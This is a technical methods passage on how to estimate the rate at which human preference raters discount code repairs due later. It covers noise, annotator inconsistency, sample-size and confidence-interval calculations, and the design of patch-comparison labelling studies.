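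Noise that grows with delay can also make the discount curve look hyperbolic. Suppose the noise variance rises linearly, reaching 2.25 times its starting value at 90 days. Patient raters then seem to give a repair a weight of 0.67 at 90 days and 0.41 at a year, an even flatter tail than the hyperbolic function, which gives 0.33 at a year. Unlike the patient forecasters discussed earlier, who shrink their estimates of later costs, these raters estimate correctly on average, and only their choices become less reliable.

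Pairs that differ in immediate quality can separate noise from discounting, just as they earlier separated a rater's noise from the weight she gives repairs. For example, a quality advantage might add 1 to the log-odds that raters choose a patch when the repair is due now. When the repair is due in 90 days, the same advantage still adds 1 if raters only discount, but it adds 0.67 if their choices have become 1.5 times as noisy.

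### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the difficulty of the calculation alone could produce hyperbolic choices. They asked 500 people how much money at an earlier date would be worth as much to them as a later payment of $40 to $52, with delays of up to seven years. The same people also valued "atemporal mirrors" of these payments. For example, a mirror might immediately pay $50 reduced by 4% twelve times in a row. Nobody has to wait, so impatience can't affect the answer, and anyone who wants the most money should apply the 4% the same way at every step.

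People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, so their implied impatience fell as the number of steps rose. This fall was 86% as strong as with real delays. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic function to the mirror answers gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as evidence of present bias, although the task involved no choice between present and future. Answers to matching delay and mirror questions had a correlation of 0.34 across people.

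In a second experiment, 645 people answered some of the same delay questions twice, and 60% of the repeated answers differed. They also rated how sure they were of each answer. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, implied annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had some doubt and by a factor of 2 when they had none. Among answers with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the fall was only a tenth as strong as among the rest. Presenting the amounts or dates as sums to be worked out within 25 seconds made people's answers more inconsistent and more hyperbolic.

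Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes account for at least 90% of the decline in impatience. The mirror tasks and the harder sums are good evidence that mistakes can produce the pattern, but the 90% figure comes from comparing different answers, and people who answer confidently may differ in other ways. Participants also filled in long lists of choices between amounts. A habit such as switching near the middle of a list would affect both the delay and the mirror tasks, and it might have no counterpart when a rater compares two patches.

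The results directly support the idea that noise grows with delay. The spread of answers between people grew as the delay lengthened, and it grew almost as much with the number of shrinking steps, where everyone faced the same 4%. Self-reported doubt more than doubled between delays of under a month and delays of seven years, but it rose little after the first year or two.

A hyperbolic curve in labels is therefore poor evidence that raters want the user to care especially about the near future. Raters may have treated 90 days and a year too much alike because weighing hours against days is hard. A developer who respects raters' preferences has no reason to preserve such an error, and raters may not want it preserved either. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021), people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice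 to be more patient.

Enke and colleagues found better evidence of present bias when they moved both payments later by the same four to six months. Implied annual impatience fell by about 4 percentage points with real delays but rose by a similar amount in the mirrors, which had no real delays. The fall was no larger among people with more doubt. Present bias measured this way was real, but much smaller than the shape of the curve suggested.

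The same test works when both patches need repairs. Suppose patch C needs 30 hours of work in 30 days and patch A needs 40 hours in 90 days. With κ at 0.3 and k at 0.0111, hyperbolic raters choose patch A 68% of the time. If both repairs move 180 days later, they choose it 43% of the time. Exponential raters who think the patches equally good today would stay on the same side of 50% after the move, whatever their discount rate. Random lapses and growing noise can move a share towards 50% but not past it, so a crossing is much stronger evidence of hyperbolic discounting than a curve is. A pool of exponential raters with different rates could still produce a crossing.

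### Annotators who contradict themselves

Inconsistency is common in AI preference data too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of similar items on a scale of 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of 673 such pairs. Some of those prompts deserved different ratings, but even among 281 pairs of paraphrases, 17% had ratings more than 30 points apart.

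Random inconsistency would make averages less precise without moving them in any particular direction. In PluriHarms, however, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. These are also ratings of single items rather than pairwise labels. Still, the result suggests that filtering can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

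They also consider the objection that a richer noise model could absorb all this. They answer that a person with no opinion, a person who forms an opinion from the wording and a person who misread the task need different treatment. For a discount rate, the objection is partly right. A lapse parameter handles labels that contain no information, provided they fall evenly on both patches, but it doesn't handle labels that depend on whether a description says "technical debt" or "minor cleanup".

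### A proposed audit of raters' working conditions

Raters may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this but present no rater data. In their model, a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, which changes their probability of choosing a given output by δ. The average share of labels choosing that output then changes by fδ, however many raters there are. If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the share changes by 3 points. Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so a given number of labels provides less information.

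Their main hypothesis is that prolonged exposure to distressing material makes raters prefer emotionally validating answers. The most direct of their five predictions is that this preference grows with exposure, but testing it requires data that only the companies have. Outsiders would have to use substitutes such as session length, gaps between labels and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. If preferences stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

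The same arithmetic applies to fatigue among code raters, if fatigue has any such effect. Suppose it raises patch A's share by 3 points. If it does so equally at both delays, the apparent rate for the four-hour repair rises from 0.0045 to 0.0050. If raters see the 90-day repairs only at the end of a session, the apparent rate rises to 0.0066. Mixing the delays within each session prevents the larger error.

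### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | The same pair twice, far enough apart that raters forget it | Measure inconsistency | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Lapse parameter | Pairs with an obvious answer | Remove the pull of careless labels towards 50% | Sensitive to error when repairs are large |
| Order term | A record of which output came first | Correct for a shared position habit | Misses habits that differ between raters |
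| Filtering raters | Several checks per rater | Remove people who rarely read the outputs | Can remove real differences |

Repeated items alone don't show whether a rater discounts later repairs or finds them harder to judge. In either case, a rater who chooses patch A 31% of the time will give the same answer twice in 57% of repeats. Repeats are most useful with the quality-gap comparison above, or for measuring differences between raters.

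Estimating a lapse parameter requires outside evidence, such as labels on a visibly broken patch. If 10% of those labels favour the broken patch, researchers can put the lapse rate at 20% and solve the formula for p. Errors in the flipped share distort the corrected rate much less with moderate repairs. Overestimating that share as 12% would turn the true rate of 0.0045 into 0.0058 with the ten-hour repair, but into 0.0046 with the four-hour repair.

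**An order term** is easy to add if the data record the display order, but some datasets store only the winning and losing responses. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) combines a single position coefficient with random ordering, which is a sensible default. But if half the raters lean towards the first patch and half towards the second, the shared coefficient is zero while the shrinkage remains. With enough labels per rater, a model can fit a separate coefficient for each one, as Liu and colleagues' model does. Adding position effects improved that model's predictions on all four datasets and, on three of them, changed which judges a low-sensitivity rule would discard.

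Filtering out inconsistent raters carries the greatest risk, because indifferent raters look careless. Take the earlier pool in which half the raters don't discount and half discount at 0.01 a day. When the four-hour repair is due in a year, the impatient half hardly care which patch they get, so they repeat their answer only 50% of the time, compared with 64% for the patient half. Suppose researchers keep only raters who repeat their answer on at least six of ten such pairs. About 74% of the patient raters pass but only 38% of the impatient ones. Because the filter removes more of the impatient raters, the apparent rate over a year falls from 0.0021 to 0.0013.

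Giving suspect labels less weight can do the same. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, then gives the likely ones less weight. In tests on simulated labels, this made the trained models less biased. But an evaluator that treats discounting as a bias would flag labels that favour patch A. Giving those labels half weight would lower the estimated rate for the four-hour repair from 0.0045 to 0.0026.

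Researchers can avoid most of this bias by screening raters on pairs where delay plays no part. For example, patient and impatient raters should both reject a patch that doesn't run.

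## How many labels a usable estimate needs

Even careful labels contain random error, and a discount rate takes many labels to estimate because it depends on the difference between two preferences. In the worked example, a few dozen labels would show that raters prefer patch B to patch A. Several hundred would show that they discount at all, and several thousand would estimate the rate to within 20%. These sample sizes are based on invented shares, so they illustrate the method but don't replace a pilot study.

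### The standard error of the log ratio

Suppose researchers collect n independent labels at each of two delays, and the patches have the same immediate quality. Patch A's observed share then has variance p(1−p)/n. The delta method turns this into the variance of a function of the share by multiplying it by the square of the function's slope. The log-odds have slope 1/[p(1−p)], so the fitted coefficient has variance

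$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} .$$

The slope of ln β is 1/β, so taking the logarithm divides this variance by β². The two delays use different labels, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}\!\left(\ln\frac{\hat\beta_1}{\hat\beta_2}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{\beta_1^2\,p_1(1-p_1)}+\frac{1}{\beta_2^2\,p_2(1-p_2)}\right]} .$$

The standard error of ρ is the standard error of the log ratio divided by d₂ − d₁. With an immediate coefficient of 1.2 and a 90-day coefficient of 0.8, the terms in the square bracket are 3.90 and 7.30, and the standard error of the log ratio is 3.35/√n. The 90-day coefficient contributes nearly twice as much variance as the immediate one, mainly because it is smaller.

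A test at the 5% level has 80% power (it detects a real effect in 80% of studies) when the effect is 2.80 standard errors from zero. The effect here is ln 1.5, or 0.405, so

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.80\times 3.35}{0.405}\right)^2 \approx 535 \text{ labels per delay.}$$

A study of this size can show that raters discount, but it can't estimate the rate precisely. If the estimate equaled the true rate, its 95% interval would run from 0.0014 to 0.0077 a day, or half-lives of 512 to 91 days. To correct for the discounting of a repair due in a year, a developer would have to multiply the repair's weight by between 1.6 and 16.

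For an interval of plus or minus 20% around ρ, 1.96 standard errors must equal a fifth of 0.405. That takes about 6,550 labels per delay and narrows the one-year correction to between 3.7 and 7.2. This target takes about 12 times as many labels as detection, whatever the coefficients.

| Hours of repair | Coefficients, now and at 90 days | Labels per delay to detect discounting | Labels per delay for ρ ± 20% |
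|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 7,000 | 85,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 535 | 6,550 |
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 230 | 2,830 |
| 20 | 6 and 4 | 710 | 8,650 |

A one-hour repair barely affects the choice, so detecting the small change in its effect takes thousands of labels. A 20-hour repair affects the choice so strongly that almost nobody chooses patch A. With 710 labels, about two would favour patch A when the repair is due now, so the formula is only a rough guide in the 20-hour row. Ten-hour repairs look like the best option, although careless labels distort the estimated rate more at that length.

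If raters discount exponentially, moving the later repair from 90 days to 270 also reduces the number of labels needed for a 20% margin, from 6,550 per delay to about 2,370. Beyond 270 days, the number rises again because the later coefficient becomes too small to measure well. If raters don't discount exponentially, the 270-day comparison estimates an average rate over a longer period, which may differ from the 90-day rate.

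When researchers don't know that the patches are equally good, they also need the repair-free comparison. If that comparison gets as many labels as each delay, detection takes about 570 labels in each of the three conditions, or 1,700 altogether instead of 1,070.

### Ratios with a weak denominator

With 200 labels per delay on the one-hour repair, the estimate of the 90-day coefficient, whose true value is 0.2, has a standard error of 0.14. In about 8% of such studies the estimate would be zero or below, and the ratio formula would give no rate. In others it would be just above zero, which would make the rate look much too high. An estimate of 0.02, for example, would give a rate of 0.030 a day, more than six times the true one.

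Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why the usual confidence intervals fail in such cases. If the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no finite mean or variance. The delta method always gives a finite interval, but when the denominator could be zero, the data may be compatible with arbitrarily large ratios. Franz cites a proof that the true coverage of any method that always gives a bounded interval can fall arbitrarily far below its stated confidence level.

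Fieller's method avoids the division. If R is the true ratio, then β₁ − Rβ₂ is zero, so the interval contains every R for which the estimated difference is close enough to zero:

$$\big(\hat\beta_1-R\hat\beta_2\big)^2 \le 1.96^2\,\big(v_1+R^2v_2\big) .$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two coefficients. If both coefficients use the same repair-free comparison, their errors are correlated and the right-hand bracket gains the term −2R times their covariance. Taking logarithms of the limits and dividing by 90 gives limits for ρ.

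For the four-hour repair with 535 labels per delay, Fieller's interval is 0.0014 to 0.0079, almost the same as the delta interval. For the one-hour repair with 500 labels and estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, the delta interval runs from −0.007 to 0.016 and Fieller's from −0.008 to 0.028. With 300 labels and the same estimates, Fieller's interval includes every rate above −0.013 a day, with no upper limit. This is reasonable because 300 labels are too few to rule out that raters ignore a 90-day repair completely.

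In Franz's simulations, the delta method worked well when the denominator's standard error was less than a third of its value. Meeting that condition takes about 66 labels per delay for the four-hour repair and about 910 for the one-hour repair. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, found that the delta method, Fieller's method and two simulation-based methods mostly agreed. The delta method was the most accurate with well-behaved data, and the bootstrap, which re-estimates the ratio on resampled data, worked better with noisy data. But ordinary bootstrap intervals, like delta method intervals, are always finite, so both fail when the denominator is close to zero.

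Franz warns against reporting a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, because this can make the real confidence level of the published intervals arbitrarily low. Franz also warns against averaging ratios calculated for each person. Some individual denominators fall close to zero by chance, which can bias the average, and a larger sample then narrows the interval around the wrong value. Researchers should therefore not average discount factors computed separately for each rater.

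Fieller's method suits a ratio of two coefficients. If the model also has a lapse rate, a detection probability or a curved discount function, a profile-likelihood interval is more practical. Researchers fix ρ at one value, fit the other parameters, and record the log-likelihood. They repeat this over a range of values and keep every ρ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest. Like Fieller's interval, the result can be lopsided or unbounded.

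### Several labels from the same rater

The calculations so far assume independent labels, but a study usually collects many from each rater. A rater who dislikes repairs will reject patch A again and again, so her twentieth label adds less information than her first. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance. For a simple choice share, it is the variance of the raters' choice probabilities divided by p(1−p), the variance of a single label. If each rater gives m labels of the same kind, the variance of the share increases by the design effect,

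$$1+(m-1)\times\mathrm{ICC} .$$

With 20 labels per rater and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Detecting discounting then takes about 1,040 labels per delay instead of 535, and reaching the 20% margin takes 12,800. A rater's labels count for at most 1/ICC independent labels, which is 20 here, however many she gives.

An ICC of 0.05 is plausible for the pools discussed earlier. In the pool where half the raters don't discount and half discount at 0.01 a day, the ICC is 0.026 for the 90-day repair. In the pool where an immediate repair lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for half the raters and by 2.0 for the rest, it is 0.10 for that repair.

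Showing every rater both delays avoids most of the loss if raters differ mainly in how much they mind repairs. In the second of those pools, with 20 labels per rater, detecting discounting takes about 2,200 labels per delay if half the raters see only immediate repairs and the other half see only 90-day ones. It takes about 850 per delay if every rater labels ten of each. A rater who minds repairs more has larger coefficients at both delays, so her effect on the ratio nearly cancels.

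This doesn't work when raters differ in the discount rate itself. In the half-patient pool, the same change of design saves only about 13%. The number of raters then limits precision. If the standard deviation of the raters' rates equals their mean, estimating the mean rate to within 20% takes at least 96 raters, or (1.96/0.2)², even if each gives unlimited labels.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used existing safety data to measure how repeated raters affect the number of ratings an evaluation needs. They resampled human ratings to simulate two AI models, randomly changing 30% of one model's responses, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to distinguish the two. One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. On seven of eight measures,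 500 ratings were enough when the resampling ignored the batches, but 1,000 to 2,500 were needed when it kept each batch with its own raters. An analyst who treats repeated labels as independent can therefore claim a significant result from too little data. For a discount rate, the standard errors should at least allow for correlation within each rater, which the hierarchical model does directly.

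### More raters, more prompts or more labels per pair

Prompts cause the same problem as raters if people discount differently from one coding task to another. Suppose the log of the 90-day discount factor varies between raters with standard deviation ω_r and between prompts with standard deviation ω_t. With J raters, T prompts and n labels per delay, all spread evenly, the squared standard error of the average log ratio is roughly

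$$\frac{\omega_r^2}{J}+\frac{\omega_t^2}{T}+\frac{11.2}{n} .$$

The last term is the sampling error described earlier. More labels from the same raters on the same prompts reduce only that term. In the table, both standard deviations are 0.3 and each prompt has one pair of patches.

| Raters | Prompts | Labels per delay | Labels per pair at each delay | Margin around ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 | ±28% |
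| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | ±26% |
| 400 | 400 | 10,000 | 25 | ±19% |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 | ±17% |

Collecting 10,000 labels from 400 raters on 400 prompts gives nearly the same precision as collecting 40,000 labels from 200 raters on 200 prompts. Adding raters and prompts also means recruiting more people and writing more patches.

Studies of AI evaluation disagree about whether to add items or add ratings per item, partly because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items helped when the measure counted how often one model beat another, while more ratings per item helped when it compared average errors. Pandita and colleagues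 found that measures of the whole spread of opinion often needed 40 to 100 ratings per item.

A pooled discount rate averages over prompts, so adding prompts seems better than adding labels per pair. Several labels per pair are still needed to distinguish rater effects from prompt effects.

### Testing whether raters overlooked the cost

Finding out whether raters overlooked the 90-day repair or discounted it takes far fewer labels than measuring a rate. In the earlier disclosure example, patch A's share falls from 31.0% to 20.2% if they had overlooked it and doesn't change if they had discounted it. The test is an ordinary comparison of two shares with no ratio involved, so the number of labels in each arm for 80% power is

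$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{0.310\times0.690+0.202\times0.798}{(0.310-0.202)^2} \approx 250 .$$

The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.80. Two arms of 250 labels are therefore enough, which is less than half the number needed to detect discounting. A researcher with a small budget should probably run this test first, because a precise discount rate is of little use if raters never saw the repair.

The number of labels needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. If 29% of raters ignored the notice, as in the earlier example, each arm would need about 520 labels. If raters both overlooked and discounted the repair, so that disclosure lowered the share only to 25.0%, each arm would need about 875.

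Even if the two arms show no difference, some raters could still have missed the repair. With 250 labels per arm and a share of 31.0% in both, the 95% interval for the difference would be plus or minus 8 percentage points. That interval excludes the full fall of 10.8 points but includes a fall of 5.

### When preference studies can detect anything

Before estimating how a preference changes with delay, researchers have to be able to detect the preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined how often studies of AI outputs can do this. If δ is the distance between the true share and 50%, detecting a preference with 90% power takes about

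$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

independent judgements. A margin of 10 percentage points takes 263, and a margin of 5 points takes about 1,050. Lee then counted the small margins in four datasets, leaving out ties. Besides Chatbot Arena, these were MT-Bench, which compares chatbots on a fixed set of questions, Pick-a-Pic, which compares generated images, and BigCodeArena, which compares code that voters can run.

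| Dataset | Comparisons | Margin of 10 points or less | Median margin among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 6 (18%) | 7.2 points |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 3 (20%) | 3.7 points |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 710 (14%) | 4.5 points |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 27 (41%) | 4.9 points |

Most comparisons were easier than this. The median margin in Chatbot Arena was 32 points, but Lee included only pairs with at least 200 votes, and he thinks clear differences tend to get more votes. The Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena figures are less reliable because they include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, the standard error of a share is about 16 points.

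The high proportion of near-ties for code is discouraging for estimating a discount rate from existing code comparisons. However, a small overall margin doesn't prove that raters ignore repairs. A chatbot may write better fixes that need more repair later, and the two effects may cancel.

By Lee's formula, detecting the preference against patch A takes about 36 labels when the four-hour repair is due now and 73 when it is due in 90 days. With a one-hour repair, it takes about 475 labels when the repair is due now and 1,060 when it is due in 90 days. So if raters in a pilot hardly distinguish the patches even when the repair is due now, that is a good reason to change the patches before paying for more labels.

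Lee also tested whether it helps to concentrate judgements on the most informative types of prompt. He proves that this can't help much when all types are about equally informative. In replays of the MT-Bench judgements, it raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%. His result doesn't rule out larger gains from choosing questions adaptively, such as picking repair sizes and delays as labels come in, because that changes how informative each comparison is.

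Lee found almost no correlation between judgements of the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every judgement there had its own prompt. The result is therefore not evidence that labels are uncorrelated when one rater labels many pairs.

### Planning by simulation

Formulas become unwieldy once a study has repeated raters, several delays and missed repairs, but simulation can handle all of these. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* to plan a listening study that ranked 24 systems for turning recordings into sheet music. Each simulated participant made 30 pairwise choices. The researchers defined power as the chance of recovering a stable ranking, including a stable top five, that different ways of combining the choices agreed on.

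Across 300 simulated studies, power was 76% with 40 participants, 87% with 60, 92% with 80 and 95% with 100. An earlier run of only 80 simulations gave 82.5% for 60 participants, so a planner also needs enough simulations. The team aimed for 100 participants and finished with 106, who gave 3,180 judgements for $1,060 in total. At that price, the 13,100 labels needed for a 20% margin around ρ would cost about $4,400, but programmers reading two patches would surely charge more than listeners.

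Ranking systems is a different task from estimating a discount rate, so the number of participants doesn't carry over, but success can still be defined by the study's purpose. For the patches, success might mean an interval that contains the true rate and is no wider than plus or minus 20%. Researchers can simulate this as follows.

1. Draw the true parameters. These include the discount rate, the weight of an hour of repair, the differences between raters and prompts, and a plausible lapse rate.
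2. Generate labels with the planned numbers of raters, prompts and delays. For each label, calculate the probability of choosing patch A and draw a choice at random.
3. Refit the model to the simulated labels, using the same method and type of interval as in the real analysis.
4. Record the estimated rate, the width of its interval and whether the interval contains the true rate. Keep a count of failed fits and unbounded intervals instead of discarding them.
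5. Repeat this about 1,000 times, then calculate the bias (the average error), the coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true rate) and the typical width. Report the median error too, because a few weak denominators can produce enormous rates.
6. Change the number of raters, prompts or labels until the results are good enough.

With 1,000 simulated studies, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the intervals have the right coverage but are too wide, the study needs more labels or stronger contrasts. If coverage is too low, the interval method or the model needs to change.

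Researchers should also generate some labels from a different model than the one they fit. Suppose 10% of labels on the ten-hour repair are flipped and the analyst ignores this. The apparent rate is then 0.0029 instead of 0.0045, as in the earlier table. By the delta method, an interval from 230 labels per delay would still be wide enough to contain the true rate in about 84% of studies. With 2,830 labels per delay, the interval would narrow around the wrong value and coverage would drop to about 9%. The four-hour repair needs 6,550 labels for the nominal 20% margin, but its coverage would be about 92% with the same share of labels flipped, so it is the better choice despite needing more labels.

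## Designing a labelling study that varies delay and visibility

In real code, problems that appear later are often harder to see, so labels on ordinary outputs mix the effect of delay with the effect of labellers missing the problem. A new labelling study can separate the two by assigning delay and visibility independently and at random. The patch figures below are again invented.

### Writing the patches

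Badly written code has no set date by which it must be repaired, so researchers have to supply one. Suppose raters compare two patches for a bug in a program that takes card payments. Both patches fix the bug and pass the same tests, but patch A calls an old version of the payment service, which the provider will switch off on a set date. If patch A is used, somebody must move the program to the new version by then, whereas patch B already uses the new version. Researchers can vary the delay by changing the switch-off date, without touching the code. The service should be fictional, because raters could look up a real one.

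Researchers can measure how long the deferred repair takes by asking several programmers to make the move and timing them. If their median time is four hours, the study would use four hours as the repair time.

The patches also need to match on immediate quality. In a pilot, raters compare versions with no switch-off date, and researchers keep the pairs in which patch A wins between 40% and 60% of the time. With 50 pilot labels per pair, a pair in which patch A really wins 65% of the time still passes about a quarter of the time, so the main study should repeat the comparison with no switch-off date.

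### Crossing delay with visibility

The switch-off date can appear in release notes that raters may open, or in a comment inside patch A. In the disclosure arm, the date stays in the release notes, and a sentence above the patches also gives it, along with the hours of work.

The table shows the share of raters who would choose patch A in each condition. It assumes that an hour of repair due now has a weight of 0.3, that raters discount at 0.0045 a day, and that in the three columns 60%, 90% and 100% of them notice the repair, regardless of when it is due.

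| Repair needed by patch A | Release notes only | Comment in the patch | Disclosure arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours, due today (no-delay control) | 33.9% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| 4 hours, due in 90 days | 38.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| 10 hours, due in 90 days | 27.1% | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| 10 hours, due in a year | 41.5% | 37.3% | 35.9% |

The disclosure column gives the discount rate. The four-hour rows give a discount factor of 0.67 at 90 days. In the ten-hour rows, the log-odds fall from 2.0 at 90 days to 0.58 at a year, so the weight at a year is 0.29 times the weight at 90 days. Multiplying the two ratios gives a weight at a year of 0.19 times the weight today. Each ratio compares repairs of the same size, but multiplying them assumes that raters discount short and long repairs at the same rate. A small batch of ten-hour repairs due today would test that assumption.

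Comparing columns within a row gives the detection probability. Researchers should calculate it at each delay, because raters may skim past a distant date. Researchers can also record which raters open the release notes, which gives some evidence of attention without prompting anyone.

Only the middle column changes the output, which can affect its quality. Suppose raters like commented code and the comment adds 0.2 to patch A's log-odds. Patch A's share for the four-hour repair due in 90 days then rises from 32.9% to 37.4%. That is close to the 38.6% in the release-notes column, so visibility seems to matter little. The repair-free row can reveal this effect if its version of patch A has a comment of the same length saying that the old version will stay available. This control is imperfect because raters may particularly value a candid warning. Comparing the release notes with the disclosure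 arm is cleaner because the code is identical.

### Setting repair sizes and delays

Labels contain little information about the discount rate when raters nearly all agree or split about evenly. By the variance formula in the section on sample size, a label is most informative about the logarithm of a coefficient when the coefficient is 2.4 and patch A's share is 8%. For a four-hour repair due in a year, patch A's share is 44%, and the same precision requires 33 times as many labels. A share of 1% requires only about twice as many, but a few careless clicks would outnumber the deliberate choices of patch A.

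A target of 10% to 40% is reasonable. With the values above, that means repairs of 1.4 to 7.3 hours due today, 2 to 11 hours due in 90 days, and 7 to 38 hours due in a year. A seven-hour repair barely fits all three ranges, so the table uses two repair sizes. For the ten-hour repair, giving the one-year condition about 2.3 times as many labels as the 90-day condition makes the estimate of the ratio most precise.

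Researchers won't know the right repair size or longest delay in advance. To set the size, they can start with repairs due today and adjust it until about a fifth of pilot raters choose patch A. The right longest delay depends on the discount rate. With a ten-hour repair due in a year, patch A's share would be 19% at a rate of 0.002 a day but 48% at 0.01. If the pilot suggests the higher rate, shortening the longest delay to 180 days would lower the share to 38%.

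### Assigning raters and fixing the instructions

Each rater should see every row of the table, but on different bugs, because a rater who saw the same patch twice with different dates would guess the purpose of the study. Disclosure should vary between raters, because someone who has read about one switch-off date will look for others. A session might contain four comparisons from each row, in random order, plus two in which one patch is visibly broken.

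All raters should read the same instructions, which should state whose perspective to take, who maintains the program and how long it will stay in use. The instructions shouldn't mention repairs, because that would prompt raters outside the disclosure arm to consider them. The sentence shown in that arm can add that the work can't be postponed and that the hours refer to the day it falls due.

Small changes in what raters read can alter their labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short drives. One model of preference assumes that they favour the drive with more points, and the other assumes that they favour the one with less regret, meaning it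 falls less short of the best available moves. A drive that collects coins while heading away from the destination can score more points than the alternative but also have more regret. The points model doesn't count anything that happens after the drive ends, much like a rater who gives later repairs no weight.

The experiments tried to steer people towards each model and compared their labels with those of a control group.

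| What changed | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards less regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each drive's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| People learned to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| People learned this, then judged a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear shift |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | No clear shift |

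In the last experiment, replacing the control question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards points. In a follow-up with random events, a question meant to encourage a third model moved people significantly towards less regret instead. The statistical tests compared individual labels rather than people, so with nine or ten people per group the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The task was also a simple game with known rewards, which is very different from reading code.

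Still, the results support leaving words such as "immediate" out of the question unless researchers want to study their effect. They also support limiting practice to the screen and the task. If practice teaches people how to weigh a later repair against an earlier one, the fitted rate will partly measure the training. In the first experiment, people's labels followed the displayed numbers even though nobody had told them to use the numbers. This strengthens the earlier concern that a notice about the repair may also increase the weight people give to an hour.

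### Checking what raters believed

Raters act on the repair they expect, which may differ from the stated repair that researchers randomise. Researchers can measure the difference by asking raters how many hours the work will take, when it will fall due, and how likely it is that anybody will have to do it.

Suppose raters in the disclosure arm believe the statement about today's repair. They expect the repair due in 90 days to take three and a half hours instead of four, because AI tools will have improved, and they put the chance of needing it at 90%. These beliefs alone reduce its expected size to 79% of today's. The discount factor for time is then 0.67/0.79, or 0.85, and the rate falls from 0.0045 to about 0.0018 a day. Both rates are worth reporting, since the first describes the labels as given and the second removes the effect of the raters' expectations.

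Asking these questions during the task would draw attention to the repair. Instead, a separate random group can read the same screens and answer the questions without choosing a patch. Their average answers are enough to correct a pooled rate, although they don't show what any particular rater believed. If many people in the disclosure arm misremember the date, researchers should rewrite the notice after the pilot rather than remove those people from the main study, which could change the mix of patient and impatient raters.

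Including a few atemporal mirrors, which are tasks with similar arithmetic but no waiting, would help show how much of the curve comes from difficulty.

### Choosing each question from earlier answers

The table fixes every comparison in advance. An adaptive study instead chooses each comparison using the rater's answers so far. In the Bayesian version, researchers choose the comparison ξ with the highest expected information gain about the unknown parameters θ:

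$$I(\xi) = H\big[p(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[H\big[p(\theta\mid \xi, y)\big]\Big] .$$

Here y is the rater's answer, and H is entropy, which measures the researchers' uncertainty. The formula subtracts the uncertainty they expect after the answer from their current uncertainty.

Suppose a rater is equally likely to have a discount rate of zero or 0.01 a day. Her label on a repair due today can't help distinguish the two rates, because she would answer the same way under either. A label on a four-hour repair due in 90 days is expected to yield 0.013 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A ten-hour repair due in a year is expected to yield 0.136 nats, about ten times as much, because she would choose patch A 5% of the time if her rate were zero and 48% of the time if it were 0.01.

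Choosing the best next question each time can lead to a worse session than planning the questions together. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, illustrate this with the problem of cutting a line twice so that the pieces are as equal as possible. Someone who plans only one cut at a time starts in the middle, and the second cut then leaves uneven pieces. The best cuts are at one third and two thirds. Their method trains a neural network on simulated experiments before the study to choose questions that work well together. During the study, the network can then choose each question almost instantly.

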